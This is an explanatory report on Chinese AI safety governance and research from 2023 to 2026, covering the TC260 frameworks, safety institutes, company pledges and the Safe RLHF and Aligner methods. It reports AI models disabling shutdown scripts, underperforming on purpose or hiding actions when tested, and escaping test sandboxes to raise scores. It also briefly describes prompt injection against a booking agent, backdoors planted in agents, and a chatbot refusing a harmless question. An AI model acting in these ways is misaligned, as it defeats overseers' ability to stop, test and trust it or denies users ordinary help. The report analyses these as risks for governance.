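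Version 3.0 criticizes both open and closed models. Users can remove or weaken an open model's safeguards, and the developer cannot repair all the copies. A closed model's maker alone sets the rules for its safeguards, and outsiders struggle to audit those rules. The criticism of closed models applies mostly to American companies. It also fits the case that Chinese developers make for their own products. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that they promote open-weight models partly because security teams can inspect and modify them.

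Version 2.0 added a warning that extremists might get dangerous knowledge about weapons through retrieval-augmented generation, in which an AI system looks up documents while it prepares an answer. One of the countermeasures that Sheehan and Singer quote is to exclude sensitive weapons data from training, in nearly the same words as in version 1.0. But a system that looks up documents can find this material even if it was never in the training data. Filters on the documents a system may retrieve, or on its answers, would address the new problem more directly.

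### Agents, robots and cyberattacks in version 3.0

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) explains in its preface that the framework was revised because AI had moved from "answering questions" to "executing tasks". Its section on application risks now starts with agents, rather than with harmful content as in version 1.0.

TC260 divides the risks of agents into four groups, illustrated here with an assistant that books business trips. Its permissions may be too broad, letting it spend from any account in the company. Its planning may go wrong, for example if hidden instructions on a hotel's web page replace the user's goal with an attacker's. The tools it calls may be compromised, such as a fare search that returns false prices. Its memory may contain errors or planted entries that distort every later booking. A content filter of the kind that chatbot developers must install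 would catch few of these failures, because they can happen without the assistant writing anything illegal.

The second new category is embodied AI, which senses and acts in the physical world through robots, vehicles or other machines. An embodied system that hallucinates during surgery can injure the patient, where a chatbot would produce a wrong sentence. TC260 also covers the risks that people become emotionally dependent on companion robots and that one machine's failure spreads to the rest of its group. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), the law scholar Wen Yuheng says that older governance dealt with real-world practices that had moved online, but agents' online actions now have offline effects.

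TC260 distinguishes two cyberattack risks. In the first, an attacker describes a target in ordinary language and leaves the technical work to AI. In the second, an agent with a legitimate task breaks rules and attacks a system without being asked to. A second box in the text mentions studies and tests in which advanced models completed simulated multi-step attacks, got past the limits of a test environment and connected to outside networks. The two risks call for different defences, because checking customers' identities may stop some attackers but doesn't prevent a well-meaning customer's agent from attacking a system.

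### Grading a hospital agent

Since version 2.0, TC260 has graded risks on five levels, based on how people use a system, how intelligent it is and how widely it is deployed. SESEC lists the levels as low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious.

A hypothetical agent reads patients' records, orders tests and adjusts drug doses in 40 hospitals. An assessor might score it 4 out of 5 for use, since a wrong dose can kill. It might get 3 for intelligence, because it plans and acts by itself but only on a narrow set of tasks, and 3 for scale, because it reaches many thousands of patients but is not a national service.

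The grade then depends on how the assessor combines the scores. The agent is a "major" risk if the highest score decides, but a "considerable" one if the assessor takes the average, (4 + 3 + 3) / 3 ≈ 3.3. The highest score is the safer guide for a system that can kill a patient with a single error. Sheehan and Singer describe the scheme as high-level and note that its drafters want each sector's regulators to adapt it, so health officials would have to choose how to combine the scores.

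The choice between the highest score and the average matters far more for a very capable model that a company is still testing internally. Such a model might score 5 for intelligence but 1 for use and 1 for scale, because it has no customers yet. Taking the highest score makes it "extremely serious", while the average of 2.3 makes it "moderate". Some of the incidents that worry TC260 most happened during tests, when almost nobody was using the model, so a grading rule that gives much weight to scale would miss them.

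### Loss of control in the three texts

Loss of control is the last of the 26 risks in version 1.0, after discrimination and changes in the social order. TC260 wrote that AI might in future acquire outside resources by itself, copy itself, become self-aware and try "to seize control from humans". The English text states that "there is a risk" of this, while The Straits Times wrote more hesitantly that such a future "could not be ruled out".

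In version 2.0 the drafters added a trigger, a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in AI's intelligence. They also made "trusted application, preventing loss of control" one of the principles for the whole Framework. According to an expert commentary on the CAC's website, the principle was meant to protect human survival and development. Sheehan and Singer cite Hong Yanqing, a professor at Beijing Institute of Technology, who considered the attention to extreme risks one of the most important updates.

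By version 3.0 the subject was no longer only in the future. TC260 kept escape from human control among the derivative risks, but also listed "behaviour that departs from expectations" (行为偏离预期) among the inherent risks of models. Under that heading a model may obtain permissions and resources without authorisation, deceive the people who test it, hide its real abilities or refuse instructions. A box headed "unintended autonomous behaviour" describes three kinds of incident, citing industry reports:

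- A model that receives an order to shut down edits or disables the shutdown script and carries on with its task.
- A model that notices it is in a test performs worse on purpose, or conceals what it has done, to get a more favourable result.
- A model breaks out of its isolated test environment and into real outside systems in order to raise its score.

The box includes no model names. The third case resembles a July 2026 incident in which, according to The Straits Times, escaped OpenAI agents broke into the model repository Hugging Face.

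These incidents are less dramatic than the 2024 scenario, but they are better evidence. None requires the model to be self-aware or to seek power, since each model was finishing a task or trying to raise a score. Engineers can also try to reproduce and fix these behaviours, unlike self-awareness. But TC260 attributes them in the box to "individual models" and gives no rates, so readers cannot tell how common they are.

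The preface goes further than the box, stating that AI already shows signs of speeding up its own progress through "recursive self-improvement" (自我递归提升), the process that Gao Wen's team had warned about in 2021. It calls for "attention and vigilance" over whether the speed and direction of the technology will exceed what people can foresee and control. TC260 does not go nearly as far as the team, which concluded that the default result would be catastrophic, but it calls for research on shared international rules for catastrophic AI risks. In the same opening chapter, it calls innovation and development the "first priority" (第一要务), as it had in 2024.

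### Did the remedies keep up?

In version 1.0, published in 2024, TC260 proposed two limited technical measures for the group of risks that included loss of control. One was to filter data and check outputs for discrimination, and the other was to equip systems in government, critical infrastructure and similar fields with emergency controls. Neither addresses an AI system that copies itself. The guidelines for users in those fields were more useful. They advised users to keep AI under human authorisation and to be able to switch quickly to people or older methods after an accident. Switching works whether or not the AI system follows instructions.

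Version 2.0, released in 2025, expanded both the warnings and the remedies in the 2024 version, and its remedies were more definite. It called for a system of human control at critical stages, with people keeping the final decision, and for "circuit breakers and one-click control" in extreme situations. Engineers can build and test both a circuit breaker, which halts a system automatically when it crosses a set limit, and one-click control, which lets a person stop it at once.

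The incidents in the 2026 box cast doubt on those remedies. A stop button is of little use if the model can edit the script that runs it. TC260 acknowledges that such behaviour challenges people's ability to interrupt AI and the validity of safety tests. A stronger control would be a separate system, outside the model's reach, that can cut off its computing power or cancel its passwords.

Testing has a similar weakness. In CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Li Yangchun of the Chinese institute for cyberspace research describes a three-layer evaluation system in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results, and regulators carry out spot checks. This is a good defence against a dishonest company but a poor one against a model that recognises tests, because all three layers could record the same false result. Li also wants testing to be repeated throughout a product's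 life and adapted as the technology changes, which gives testers more chances to catch such a model but does not ensure that it behaves the same way when nobody is testing it.

TC260 added substantial guidance on agents. A new appendix on managing their risks fills nine of the Chinese text's 48 pages, more than the roughly six pages of technical countermeasures for all risks combined. The countermeasures for derivative risks, which include escape from human control, take up only about one page. Page counts are a crude measure, but they suggest that the drafters had much more to recommend about agents' permissions and tools than about AI that people can no longer correct.

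TC260 also promotes the regulatory "sandbox", a supervised trial in which companies can try out new products with some tolerance for mistakes. Such a trial can show how a product behaves with real users before a wide launch. Containing a model that breaks rules depends on a different kind of sandbox, the sealed computing environment in which engineers run the model.

### From guidance to standards

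Wen Yuheng argues that a voluntary text can still matter because regulators may use it as a benchmark when they supervise AI products, and companies that follow it may win users' trust. Sheehan and Singer compare the Framework to the US standards agency's voluntary risk guide, but expect China to turn its guidance into binding rules and standards much faster.

Some evidence supports this. In January 2025, four months after version 1.0, TC260 released a draft plan of the technical standards needed to carry it out. Version 1.0 had called for standards on visible and hidden labels for AI-generated content, and some of these were in force by October 2025. Ten days after version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a national standard for classifying and grading AI applications, which could settle questions like the one about the hospital agent.

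But some of what followed the Framework did not originate with it. The deep synthesis rules had required labels on misleading synthetic content since January 2023, so the Framework built on an existing duty. SAMR and SAC, the two national standards authorities, released a draft standard on training data, *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data* (2024), five months before version 1.0. The CAC and other bodies issued guidelines for agents in May 2026, four months before TC260 gave agents their own category.

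The record is weaker on frontier risks. Version 1.0 of the framework covered weapons and loss of control, but TC260's national standard for generative AI services, released seven months later in April 2025, covers neither. Labels were easier to standardize because an inspector can see whether a video has one and companies already had to provide them. A standard on loss of control would need a reliable test for it.

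Officials acknowledge part of this gap. Wang Zhiwei, of the CAC's data and technical support centre, told state media at the launch of version 3.0 that China urgently needed routine professional testing to detect contaminated training data and backdoors in open-source components, and to measure the strength of models' safeguards. TC260 had recommended regular safety tests two years earlier. Its 2024 proposal to register systems above a threshold of computing and reasoning power has made no visible progress either. The CAC still selects services for its registry by their influence on public opinion.

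## The institutes and networks built for AI safety, 2023 to 2026

A standard on loss of control needs laboratories that can test for it and officials who can act on the results. Britain and the United States announced new government institutes for AI safety at the Bletchley summit in November 2023. China had no such institute, but several existing bodies were already doing parts of the same work. In October 2024, *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, a guide to possible Chinese partners from the think tank IAPS, recommended CAICT for evaluations, Shanghai AI Laboratory for technical research and TC260 for standards. For international cooperation, it recommended the Shanghai laboratory, a governance institute at Tsinghua University and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI). A city institute had opened in Beijing in September 2024, and China later added a national network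 and a standards group.

| Body | Status | Leading figure | Main safety task | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Government-backed laboratory | Zhou Bowen, director | Risk framework, research and tests | Safety programme presented in July 2025 |
| Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance | Serves Beijing municipality | Zeng Yi, dean | Evaluations and policy reports | September 2024 |
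| CAICT | Research institute under MIIT | Yu Xiaohui, dean | Tests of companies' models | Safety benchmark since 2024 |
| AIIA | Industry alliance guided by MIIT | – | Company pledges | First pledges in December 2024 |
| CnAISDA | Network of eight institutions | No director named at launch | Dialogue with foreign institutes | February 2025 |
| TC260's AI safety working group | Part of the national standards committee | Zhou Bowen, chair | National standards | March 2026 |

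### Laboratories and testers

Zhou Bowen presented a "45-degree law" at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2024. Under this rule, progress plotted on a graph of capability against safety should follow the diagonal, so that capability never gets far ahead of safety. Zhou also proposed yellow lines as warnings and red lines as limits. The rule is hard to apply because nobody has a common scale for the two axes.

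A year later the laboratory presented SafeWork, a set of projects meant to put the idea into practice. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* describes four of them: a risk management framework for developers, a platform for training safer models, a model trained to reason about safety, and research on formally verifying code written by AI agents. The framework sets warning indicators and red lines for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons, deception and self-replication, and the laboratory tested 18 models against it. Concordia AI co-wrote the framework, so it is not neutral. But AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, a commentary by outside researchers, also calls the work a significant step, though it rates Chinese evaluation as far less developed than evaluation in Britain or the United States.

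Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, has warned the UN Security Council that advanced AI could cause human extinction. His Beijing institute is roughly a municipal counterpart to a national safety institute. It contributed to the World Internet Conference's December 2025 report, *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*. The report lists the institute, the Institute of Automation and a Beijing laboratory for "superalignment" (aligning AI more capable than people) together, with a single group of contributors headed by Zeng, so the three may have fewer separate researchers than their names suggest. In March 2026 Zeng presented plans for a further report, on frontier AI risk, to more than 50 experts (World Internet Conference, 2026).

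CAICT has closer ties to industry. According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, companies register for its tests. CAICT usually publishes the results without naming the companies, which makes it easier to attract volunteers but means customers cannot tell which product failed. In February 2026, CAICT added tests for deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse to its benchmark.

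CAICT may give loss of control a lower priority than that list implies. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* summarises a report by a major state-affiliated think tank, almost certainly CAICT. The think tank accepted that humans could lose control of AGI, but gave this risk medium-to-low priority because it considered the loss unlikely in the near term.

Companies take part through AIIA. CSET's *China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance* reports that the alliance has hundreds of members and is part of a state effort to organise innovation.

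### The road to a national counterpart

The idea of a Chinese safety institute was raised publicly at BAAI's conference in June 2024, when the US-based physicist Max Tegmark suggested it and several Chinese panellists responded warmly. That month Zeng announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network". A safety institute opened in Shanghai in July and Zeng's opened in Beijing in September, and websites appeared that claimed to represent a Chinese counterpart to foreign safety institutes. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, interpret these efforts as a contest among groups that each hoped to become the national institute.

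In November 2024, safety institutes from nine countries and the European Union held the first meeting of an international network in San Francisco. Individual Chinese experts joined some sessions, but China was not a member. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) considers several explanations for its absence, including slow bureaucracy, deliberate exclusion by the organisers, and Chinese fear that if it founded an institute, others would turn it away. Whatever the cause, the lack of an official Chinese counterpart had become a practical disadvantage.

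The answer came on the sidelines of the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. The China AI Safety and Development Association, or CnAISDA, presented itself as the Chinese equivalent of the foreign institutes. Its eight founding members were:

- Tsinghua University, Peking University and the Institute of Automation
- BAAI, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, a laboratory led by Andrew Yao
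- CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID), both under MIIT

Zeng's Beijing institute was not on the list, although Zeng was one of the experts on CnAISDA's website, along with Yao, Xue Lan and Zhou Bowen. Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister, became the network's main public advocate.

CCID was the surprising member, since it had done little work on international AI policy. It coordinates more than twenty organisations, including the semiconductor industry's association. Singer and colleagues suggest that it might provide administrative support or argue for industrial development among members more concerned with safety.

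### Why a network

The Chinese name has always included the word "network" (网络), and it puts "development" before "safety", which is the government's usual order of priority. The English name reverses the order, so foreign safety officials see their own subject first.

Singer and colleagues give two main reasons why China chose a network. The government did not have to favour one institution in Beijing or Shanghai over the others, and it could join foreign discussions without creating a body that might impose tests on Chinese developers. Canada, France and India had already assembled their institutes from existing organisations, so China's choice was not unique.

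These explanations fit the events, but no Chinese official has given them in public. The organisers' wish to have a counterpart in time for Paris may have mattered as much, since a network of existing institutions required no new building, payroll or law. The network also postponed the question of which ministry would be in charge. The CAC, MOST, MIIT and NDRC all had a claim to AI governance, and a new agency would have had to report to one of them.

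In July 2025, Huo Fupeng, who runs an innovation centre at the NDRC, said that several institutions had set up CnAISDA "with the support of the government". Concordia AI calls this the first public confirmation of government support by an official. It strengthens an earlier guess by Singer and colleagues that the NDRC sponsored the network, though Huo did not name the sponsor.

### What it can do, compared with Britain

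Britain's AI Security Institute, founded as the AI Safety Institute, employs researchers to test models and study how developers might prove that a system is safe. CnAISDA's members do some of the same work under their own names, but the network had no staff or budget of its own in mid-2025.

| In mid-2025 | CnAISDA | British institute |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Coalition of existing institutions | New government organisation |
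| Budget | No separate budget | £50 million a year at its founding |
| Staff | No dedicated staff | More than 100 full-time |
| Tests of advanced models | Left to members | Its own teams |
| International dialogue | Main purpose | One task among several |
| Power to forbid a release | None | None |

Like CnAISDA, the British institute cannot keep a model off the market, because it is a research organisation, not a regulator. Its advantage is that one team can plan a test, run it and brief ministers on the result. For a similar test, CnAISDA would have to ask Shanghai AI Laboratory or CAICT to lend it people and computers.

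The goals in the network's founding text exceed the network's resources. The text calls on scientists and governments to agree on red lines and on countries to spend more on safety research. The English version proposes to "set early warning thresholds" for AI systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks, while the Chinese version asks only for early warning (预警) of such systems. Setting a threshold would require someone to name a measurable level of danger, which TC260 had also not done in its Framework.

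Both versions say that the international community should be able to curb the spread and operation of dangerous models. The Chinese version refers to the "means" (手段) to do so. Neither version assigns those means to CnAISDA or any Chinese agency.

### CnAISDA after Paris

The network's first large public event after the launch was a three-hour session at the World AI Conference in July 2025. It was the first of the conference's main sessions to focus explicitly on safety. Yu Xiaohui of CAICT warned that advanced AI could help people misuse chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear technology. Huo called for international work on frontier safety research and standards. The organisers also released a new version of AIIA's company pledges.

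This presented safety to a large official audience, and the pledges were at least a concrete result. But AIIA and CAICT had written the first version of the pledges before CnAISDA existed, so the network mainly brought their work to a larger audience. AI Frontiers soon afterwards described CnAISDA as more an "engagement platform" than a system of supervision.

CnAISDA's profile then seems to have fallen. IAPS's *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* contrasts its visible launch in Paris with a smaller and quieter Chinese delegation in India in February 2026. One summit is weak evidence, but CnAISDA's official purpose had not grown either. Later that year Zhao Zetong, writing for Tsinghua's governance institute, described it as a collaborative network and a platform for dialogue with safety researchers abroad, and named no testing programme.

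Foreign cooperation also faces obstacles. In March 2025 the US government put BAAI on its Entity List, which bars American organisations from trading with it or transferring technology to it. The list does not forbid conversation, but researchers at an American laboratory might reasonably worry that sharing a test method counts as a transfer. Singapore has still worked with BAAI on red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, though it worked with BAAI as a member institution and not through the network.

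### The companies' promises

On 24 December 2024, 17 Chinese companies endorsed AIIA's AI Safety Commitments. They included DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, Huawei, Zhipu AI, MiniMax and 01.AI. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19*, the companies promised to:

1. give resources to dedicated safety teams
2. test models rigorously, including by red teaming
3. strengthen data security
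4. protect the software and hardware on which AI runs
5. be more transparent and allow outside oversight
6. advance research on frontier safety, especially for agents and embodied AI

The companies also promised to identify and reduce risks throughout development, but accepted no penalties for failing to do so. The commitments resemble the pledge from the Seoul summit earlier that year, but the Seoul pledge places more emphasis on thresholds, the levels of risk that developers should define in advance as unacceptable. A Chinese signatory could keep all six promises by running many tests without deciding which results should delay a launch.

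CAICT followed up with the companies, asking for details by 15 March 2025, including how they had organised their safety teams and which datasets they used for testing. It pointed them to the risk policies of OpenAI and Anthropic and encouraged them to share their own methods. By July, a public website held summaries of 43 common practices, about seven for each promise. Concordia AI found the summaries too generic to reveal what any particular company did, so they cannot show whether a signatory had kept its promises.

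The July version added a seventh promise, to take part in international exchanges, and called for closer assessment of misuse in high-risk settings. It dropped the specific mention of agents and embodied AI. The website listed five new signatories: Honor, Sangfor, Vivo, Qi An-Xin and ZTE. Concordia AI describes them as joining the original 17, which would make 22, but AI Frontiers notes that DeepSeek and other important companies were absent from the second round. The simplest explanation is that the website kept the old names although some companies did not endorse the new text. If so, a total of 22 overstates support for the revised promises.

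AIIA took up agents again in February 2026, when 13 companies signed its separate commitments on agent safety. A month later, the open-source agent OpenClaw spread quickly through China, and AIIA began running security tests and collecting good practices from the cloud companies that hosted it.

Evidence about individual companies is scattered. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20* notes a 2025 report from Alibaba on its alignment measures, red teaming and content screening. The report is consistent with the promises on testing and transparency, but it is a self-report. Zhipu AI, MiniMax and 01.AI signed the Seoul pledge, but AI Frontiers found that none had fulfilled it by the second half of 2025. Compliance elsewhere was also patchy.

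### ByteDance builds a department

In August 2026, ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, reportedly created a top-level department for AI data and safety, equal in rank to its research unit Seed and to Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok (TechNode, *ByteDance Reportedly Forms New AI Data and Safety Department*, 2026). The pairing of data with *anquan* suggests that data protection is at least as important to the department as frontier risk.

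In October, ByteDance's Seed set up a more specialised department, Model-Alignment & Preparedness. An internal email, reported in Yicai Global's *ByteDance's Seed to Form New Unit to Tackle Advanced AI Risks*, lists its tasks as model specifications, safety assessment, alignment training, protective measures and risk monitoring. The department will focus on agents and on preventing AI from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The email does not list a power to delay launches.

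ByteDance planned to hire ten researchers and give them computing resources comparable to those of its frontier-model teams. The computing resources may matter more than the number of hires, because researchers need a lot of computing to train and test large models. Ten people is few for a company of ByteDance's size, but it would match the top of CMLKevin and Sun's informal estimate for a leading Chinese developer. AsiaOne's *China's ByteDance sets up AI safety team, launches global hiring drive* (2026) adds that Seed wants independent testing and regards safety as a condition for deploying models at scale, which gives it a commercial reason to continue.

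The state-backed newspaper *The Paper* called this the first standalone safety and alignment department at a Chinese frontier laboratory. If that is right, none of the model developers that promised "dedicated safety teams" in December 2024 had set up a standalone department 22 months later. They may have kept the promise with smaller teams inside other departments, but such teams usually report to the managers whose models they are supposed to question.

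### A working group for standards

TC260 set up its AI Safety Working Group (WG9) on 20 March 2026. Previously, a group for emerging technologies had handled AI safety alongside quantum computing. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* names Zhou Bowen as chair. The vice-chairs come from a state centre for testing information security, a research institute of the police ministry, the national computer emergency response centre, and CAICT.

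At the first meeting, on 31 March, Zhou called for anticipating frontier risks and exploring how countries could recognise each other's test results. TC260's priorities for 2026, published four days later, were more practical. They covered the grading of AI applications, a measure of companies' security capabilities, humanlike services, agents, data protection and safety "guardrails", controls that limit what a system can do. Loss of control was not listed separately, but it could come under guardrails, since the guardrail guide proposed in TC260's draft plan of January 2025 was partly meant to deal with that risk.

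WG9 also competes with an AI standards committee that MIIT had created in December 2024. That committee has a working group on safety and governance, and it planned to finish a set of industry standards within two to three years. TC260's national standards rank higher, but a company may still face two overlapping sets of requirements for the same agent.

### Wide expertise, little authority

The case for having so many bodies is that each has different expertise. Shanghai AI Laboratory understands how developers train models, the emergency response centre knows how attackers behave, and CAICT has a routine for testing companies' products. Several people hold roles in more than one body. Zhou runs a laboratory, belongs to CnAISDA's group of experts and chairs the standards group. Wei Kai of CAICT also belongs to CnAISDA and is a vice-chair of WG9. A test that proves useful in Shanghai could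 therefore become part of a national standard fairly quickly. A single agency might have taken longer to assemble these skills, and a weak director could have harmed it more.

These connections also limit the organizations' independence. Zhou's laboratory trains its own models, CAICT belongs to the ministry that promotes the industry, and AIIA collects promises from companies that are its own members.

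None of these bodies can stop a release. Suppose Shanghai AI Laboratory found, a week before a chatbot's launch, that the underlying model gives a novice real help in making a pathogen. The laboratory could warn the developer and publish its findings. AIIA could remind the company of its promises. WG9 could start work on a standard, but would not finish it until long after the launch, and CnAISDA could raise the problem with foreign experts. Only the CAC could delay a public service, through its power over registration, but its standard test has no specific item for this danger. Nothing in the companies' commitments or WG9's first priorities requires the laboratory to report the result to the CAC, or the CAC to act on it.

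The institutes' lack of authority is a reason to connect them to a regulator more than to create another institute. A rule could require developers to submit certain models to CAICT or the Shanghai laboratory, define in advance what counts as failing, and oblige the CAC to withhold registration from models that fail. This would use expertise China already has, but it would also make the institutes' work more contentious. Companies that now volunteer for anonymous tests would have reason to dispute the method and lobby over the threshold.

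The gap also affects diplomacy. AI safety talks were one result of the May 2026 summit between Presidents Trump and Xi in Beijing. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that a leader's endorsement produces "a channel rather than a process" unless agencies can evaluate models, define thresholds and authorise what follows. CnAISDA's experts could help Chinese negotiators decide which dangers to raise and how to test for them. But if the two governments agreed to hold back a certain kind of model, the CAC or a ministry would have to enforce the agreement in China.

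## What Chinese safety researchers study and have found, 2023 to 2026

Chinese researchers have published far more since 2023 on how to detect dangers in AI models and how to remove them. The CAC would need a test that reliably detects a danger to hold back a dangerous model, and the developer would need a way to remove that danger. The researchers' best-known early work tried to make a chatbot's answers harmless but still useful, and by early 2026 many were writing about agents.

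### What the paper counts measure

Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* counts an average of 6 papers a month on frontier AI safety from April to October 2023 and nearly 15 a month over the following half-year. EconoTimes, citing the 2026 edition, reports around 36 papers in June 2025 and 57 in April 2026.

The first two figures are averages and the last two are single months, which can be unusually busy before a conference deadline, but the growth is real. Concordia AI's database held more than 700 papers from April 2023 to November 2025, according to *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026), an issue of its newsletter AI Safety in China. The averages imply about 130 papers in the first 13 months (7 × 6 + 6 × 15 = 132). That leaves around 570 for the next 19 months, or 30 a month, which fits the count for June 2025.

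Concordia AI's list includes papers and preprints to which Chinese authors contributed substantially, but only if they study large models or AI models for science. This keeps the list consistent but leaves out many safety papers that used smaller models. "Chinese" is also a broad label, since the 2024 edition's leading groups include Microsoft Research Asia, and some of ByteDance's safety research came from staff in the United States.

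To find the leading groups, Concordia AI looks at the last two or three names on each paper, where senior researchers usually appear. In 2024 a group qualified if one such person had at least three papers in the database. Eleven groups did, among them:

- Peking University's Center for AI Safety and Governance, where Yang Yaodong leads much of the alignment work
- Tsinghua University's conversational AI group under Huang Minlie, and its natural language processing laboratory
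- Fudan University's natural language processing group
- Shanghai AI Laboratory
- ByteDance's Responsible AI team

Concordia AI counted 28 leading groups by July 2026, and Shanghai AI Laboratory had co-written roughly one paper in ten. The number of groups depends heavily on Concordia AI's rule for including them. The count fell from 13 to 11 between the 2023 and 2024 editions, although output was rising, because the rule had become stricter. If the rule has stayed the same since, some groups will have qualified because everyone now publishes more.

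The counts also don't measure quality. In 2024, Concordia AI used senior authors' records as a rough substitute and found that 8 of the 11 groups had someone who had won or been nominated for a best-paper award at a major conference, or who ranked among the most cited 2% in their field. Those honours were mostly for earlier work on other subjects. The counts are an even poorer guide to what companies do. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that nine leading developers had published safety test results for only 31 of 857 releases, though they may have tested others privately.

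### Strong and weak subjects

In spring 2024, alignment was the largest area of research, and work on it had expanded from improving training to questions such as how to align several agents that work together. ByteDance and Fudan researchers were working on "unlearning", or removing particular knowledge or behaviour from a trained model. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, listed one of ByteDance's papers among the best machine learning safety papers of 2023.

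Chinese research on robustness, a model's ability to withstand attack, was also strong. Researchers at Tsinghua and the company RealAI used altered images to attack Google's Bard and OpenAI's GPT-4V. A team at Shanghai AI Laboratory rewrote ordinary requests as computer code to test whether a model's safety training still worked. Researchers at Peking University and WeChat AI planted backdoors in agents that shop online or use software tools, with substantial success.

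A smaller body of work dealt with wider dangers. For example, Microsoft Research Asia and the University of Science and Technology of China studied how to control the misuse of AI in chemistry. By late 2025, *AI Safety in China* was reporting on safer protein-design models and on ways to quantify the risk that agents copy themselves.

Interpretability, which tries to explain what happens inside a model, made up a much smaller share than the other directions. This is partly because many interpretability researchers work on models too small to count as frontier AI, and the selection rule excluded such work.

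### Safe RLHF: a limit on harm

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which CAICT recommended in 2023, developers train a reward model to predict which of two answers people will consider better, then train the chatbot to produce answers that this model scores highly. But people judge answers on both helpfulness and harmlessness, which can conflict. If someone asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed reply is more helpful but a refusal is less harmful, and a person who can give only one ranking has to trade one quality against the other.

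For *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) had annotators at Peking University's data supplier first mark each answer as safe or unsafe, using 14 categories of harm. The annotators then ranked pairs of answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. They agreed with each other 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when they gave one overall ranking.

The team trained a reward model, R, on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model, C, on the harm judgments. An ordinary reward model's scores are meaningful only relative to each other. Adding 10 to every score would not change the rankings, so a limit such as "cost below zero" would be meaningless. To fix the zero point, the team assigned a cost of zero to an imagined answer on the boundary between safe and unsafe, then used the safe and unsafe labels to train C to score unsafe answers above zero and safe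 ones below it.

The chatbot's training then becomes a problem with a limit:

maximise E[R] subject to E[C] + d ≤ 0

E[R] and E[C] are the average reward and cost of the chatbot's answers, and d sets how strict the limit is. To solve the problem, Dai and colleagues used a Lagrange multiplier, λ, which acts as a price on harm. They minimised

−E[R] + λ(E[C] + d), with λ ≥ 0,

by alternately updating the chatbot and the price. When the average cost is over the limit, λ rises and harmful answers lose more of their score. When the chatbot is well within the limit, λ falls and helpfulness counts for more.

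Suppose a detailed answer has a reward of 3 and a cost of 1, while a cautious answer has a reward of 1 and a cost of −1. Training favors the answer with the higher R − λC, where R is the reward, C is the cost and λ is the weight given to cost. At λ = 0.5, the detailed answer scores 2.5 and the cautious one 1.5. At λ = 2, the detailed answer scores 1 and the cautious one 3. A developer who fixed λ in advance would have to guess the right value, which changes as the chatbot improves.

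#### Results on a small model

The team started with Alpaca-7B, a seven-billion-parameter chatbot, and trained it in three rounds. From the second round on, researchers also attacked the model with prompts and added the ones that worked to the training data. On the evaluation prompts, human judges considered 53.08% of the original model's answers harmful, but only 2.45% of those from the final version, Beaver-v3. Elo scores based on human judgments rose by 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. On the standard Elo scale, a judge would prefer Beaver-v3 to Alpaca about 89% of the time for helpfulness and 80% for harmlessness.

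For comparison, the researchers trained other versions with seven fixed penalty weights, from 0.01 to 100. With very low or very high weights, the models sacrificed one goal for the other, and even moderate weights did worse than a weight that changed during training. GPT-4, rather than human evaluators, judged this comparison.

The fall to 2.45% is large, but the test mostly covered kinds of harm that the training had also covered, because the team wrote many of the evaluation prompts for the same 14 categories and drew others from its own attacks. All the conversations had a single turn, so the test did not cover users who lead a model towards a dangerous answer step by step. The cost model also misclassified roughly one answer in seven in the last two rounds. Alpaca was a weak model even in 2023, and the result is now mainly of historical interest.

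Like the registration test for training data, the limit can also miss a rare but serious danger, because it applies to the average cost. Dai and colleagues wanted every answer to have a cost of zero or less, but could not guarantee this with their training method, so they constrained the average. If 99 answers have a cost of −1 and one disastrous answer has a cost of 50, the average is (−99 + 50) / 100 = −0.49, which satisfies the limit when d is zero.

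#### What others built on it

Several later methods change how the limit works. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes HC-RLHF, which requires the safety condition to hold with high confidence, and RAD, which constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of its average. RAD more directly addresses the disastrous one-in-a-hundred case. A third method, SafeDPO, replaces reinforcement learning with simpler supervised training. The 2026 paper's own method leaves the model unchanged and balances reward against cost while the model writes its answer.

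Researchers still disagree about whether to adjust the safety penalty during training. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) uses a fixed penalty instead, while *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) keeps the adjustable one and extends the method to models that handle images as well as text. Peking University released its data, code and trained models, which has probably helped the idea spread. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (August 2026) still used the university's reward and cost models to test a new algorithm.

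### Aligner: a small model that edits a large one

Safe RLHF requires access to the chatbot's parameters and enough computing power to retrain it. *Aligner* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2024), from the same Peking University group, leaves the chatbot unchanged and adds a second model that edits its answers. This second model takes only the user's question and the chatbot's original answer as input, so it also works on commercial models whose parameters are secret.

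If a parent asks which household cleaners are dangerous to mix, an overcautious chatbot might refuse to answer. The editor would receive the question and the refusal, and could replace the refusal with a warning that names the combinations to avoid. If the chatbot's answer were already good, the editor should copy it.

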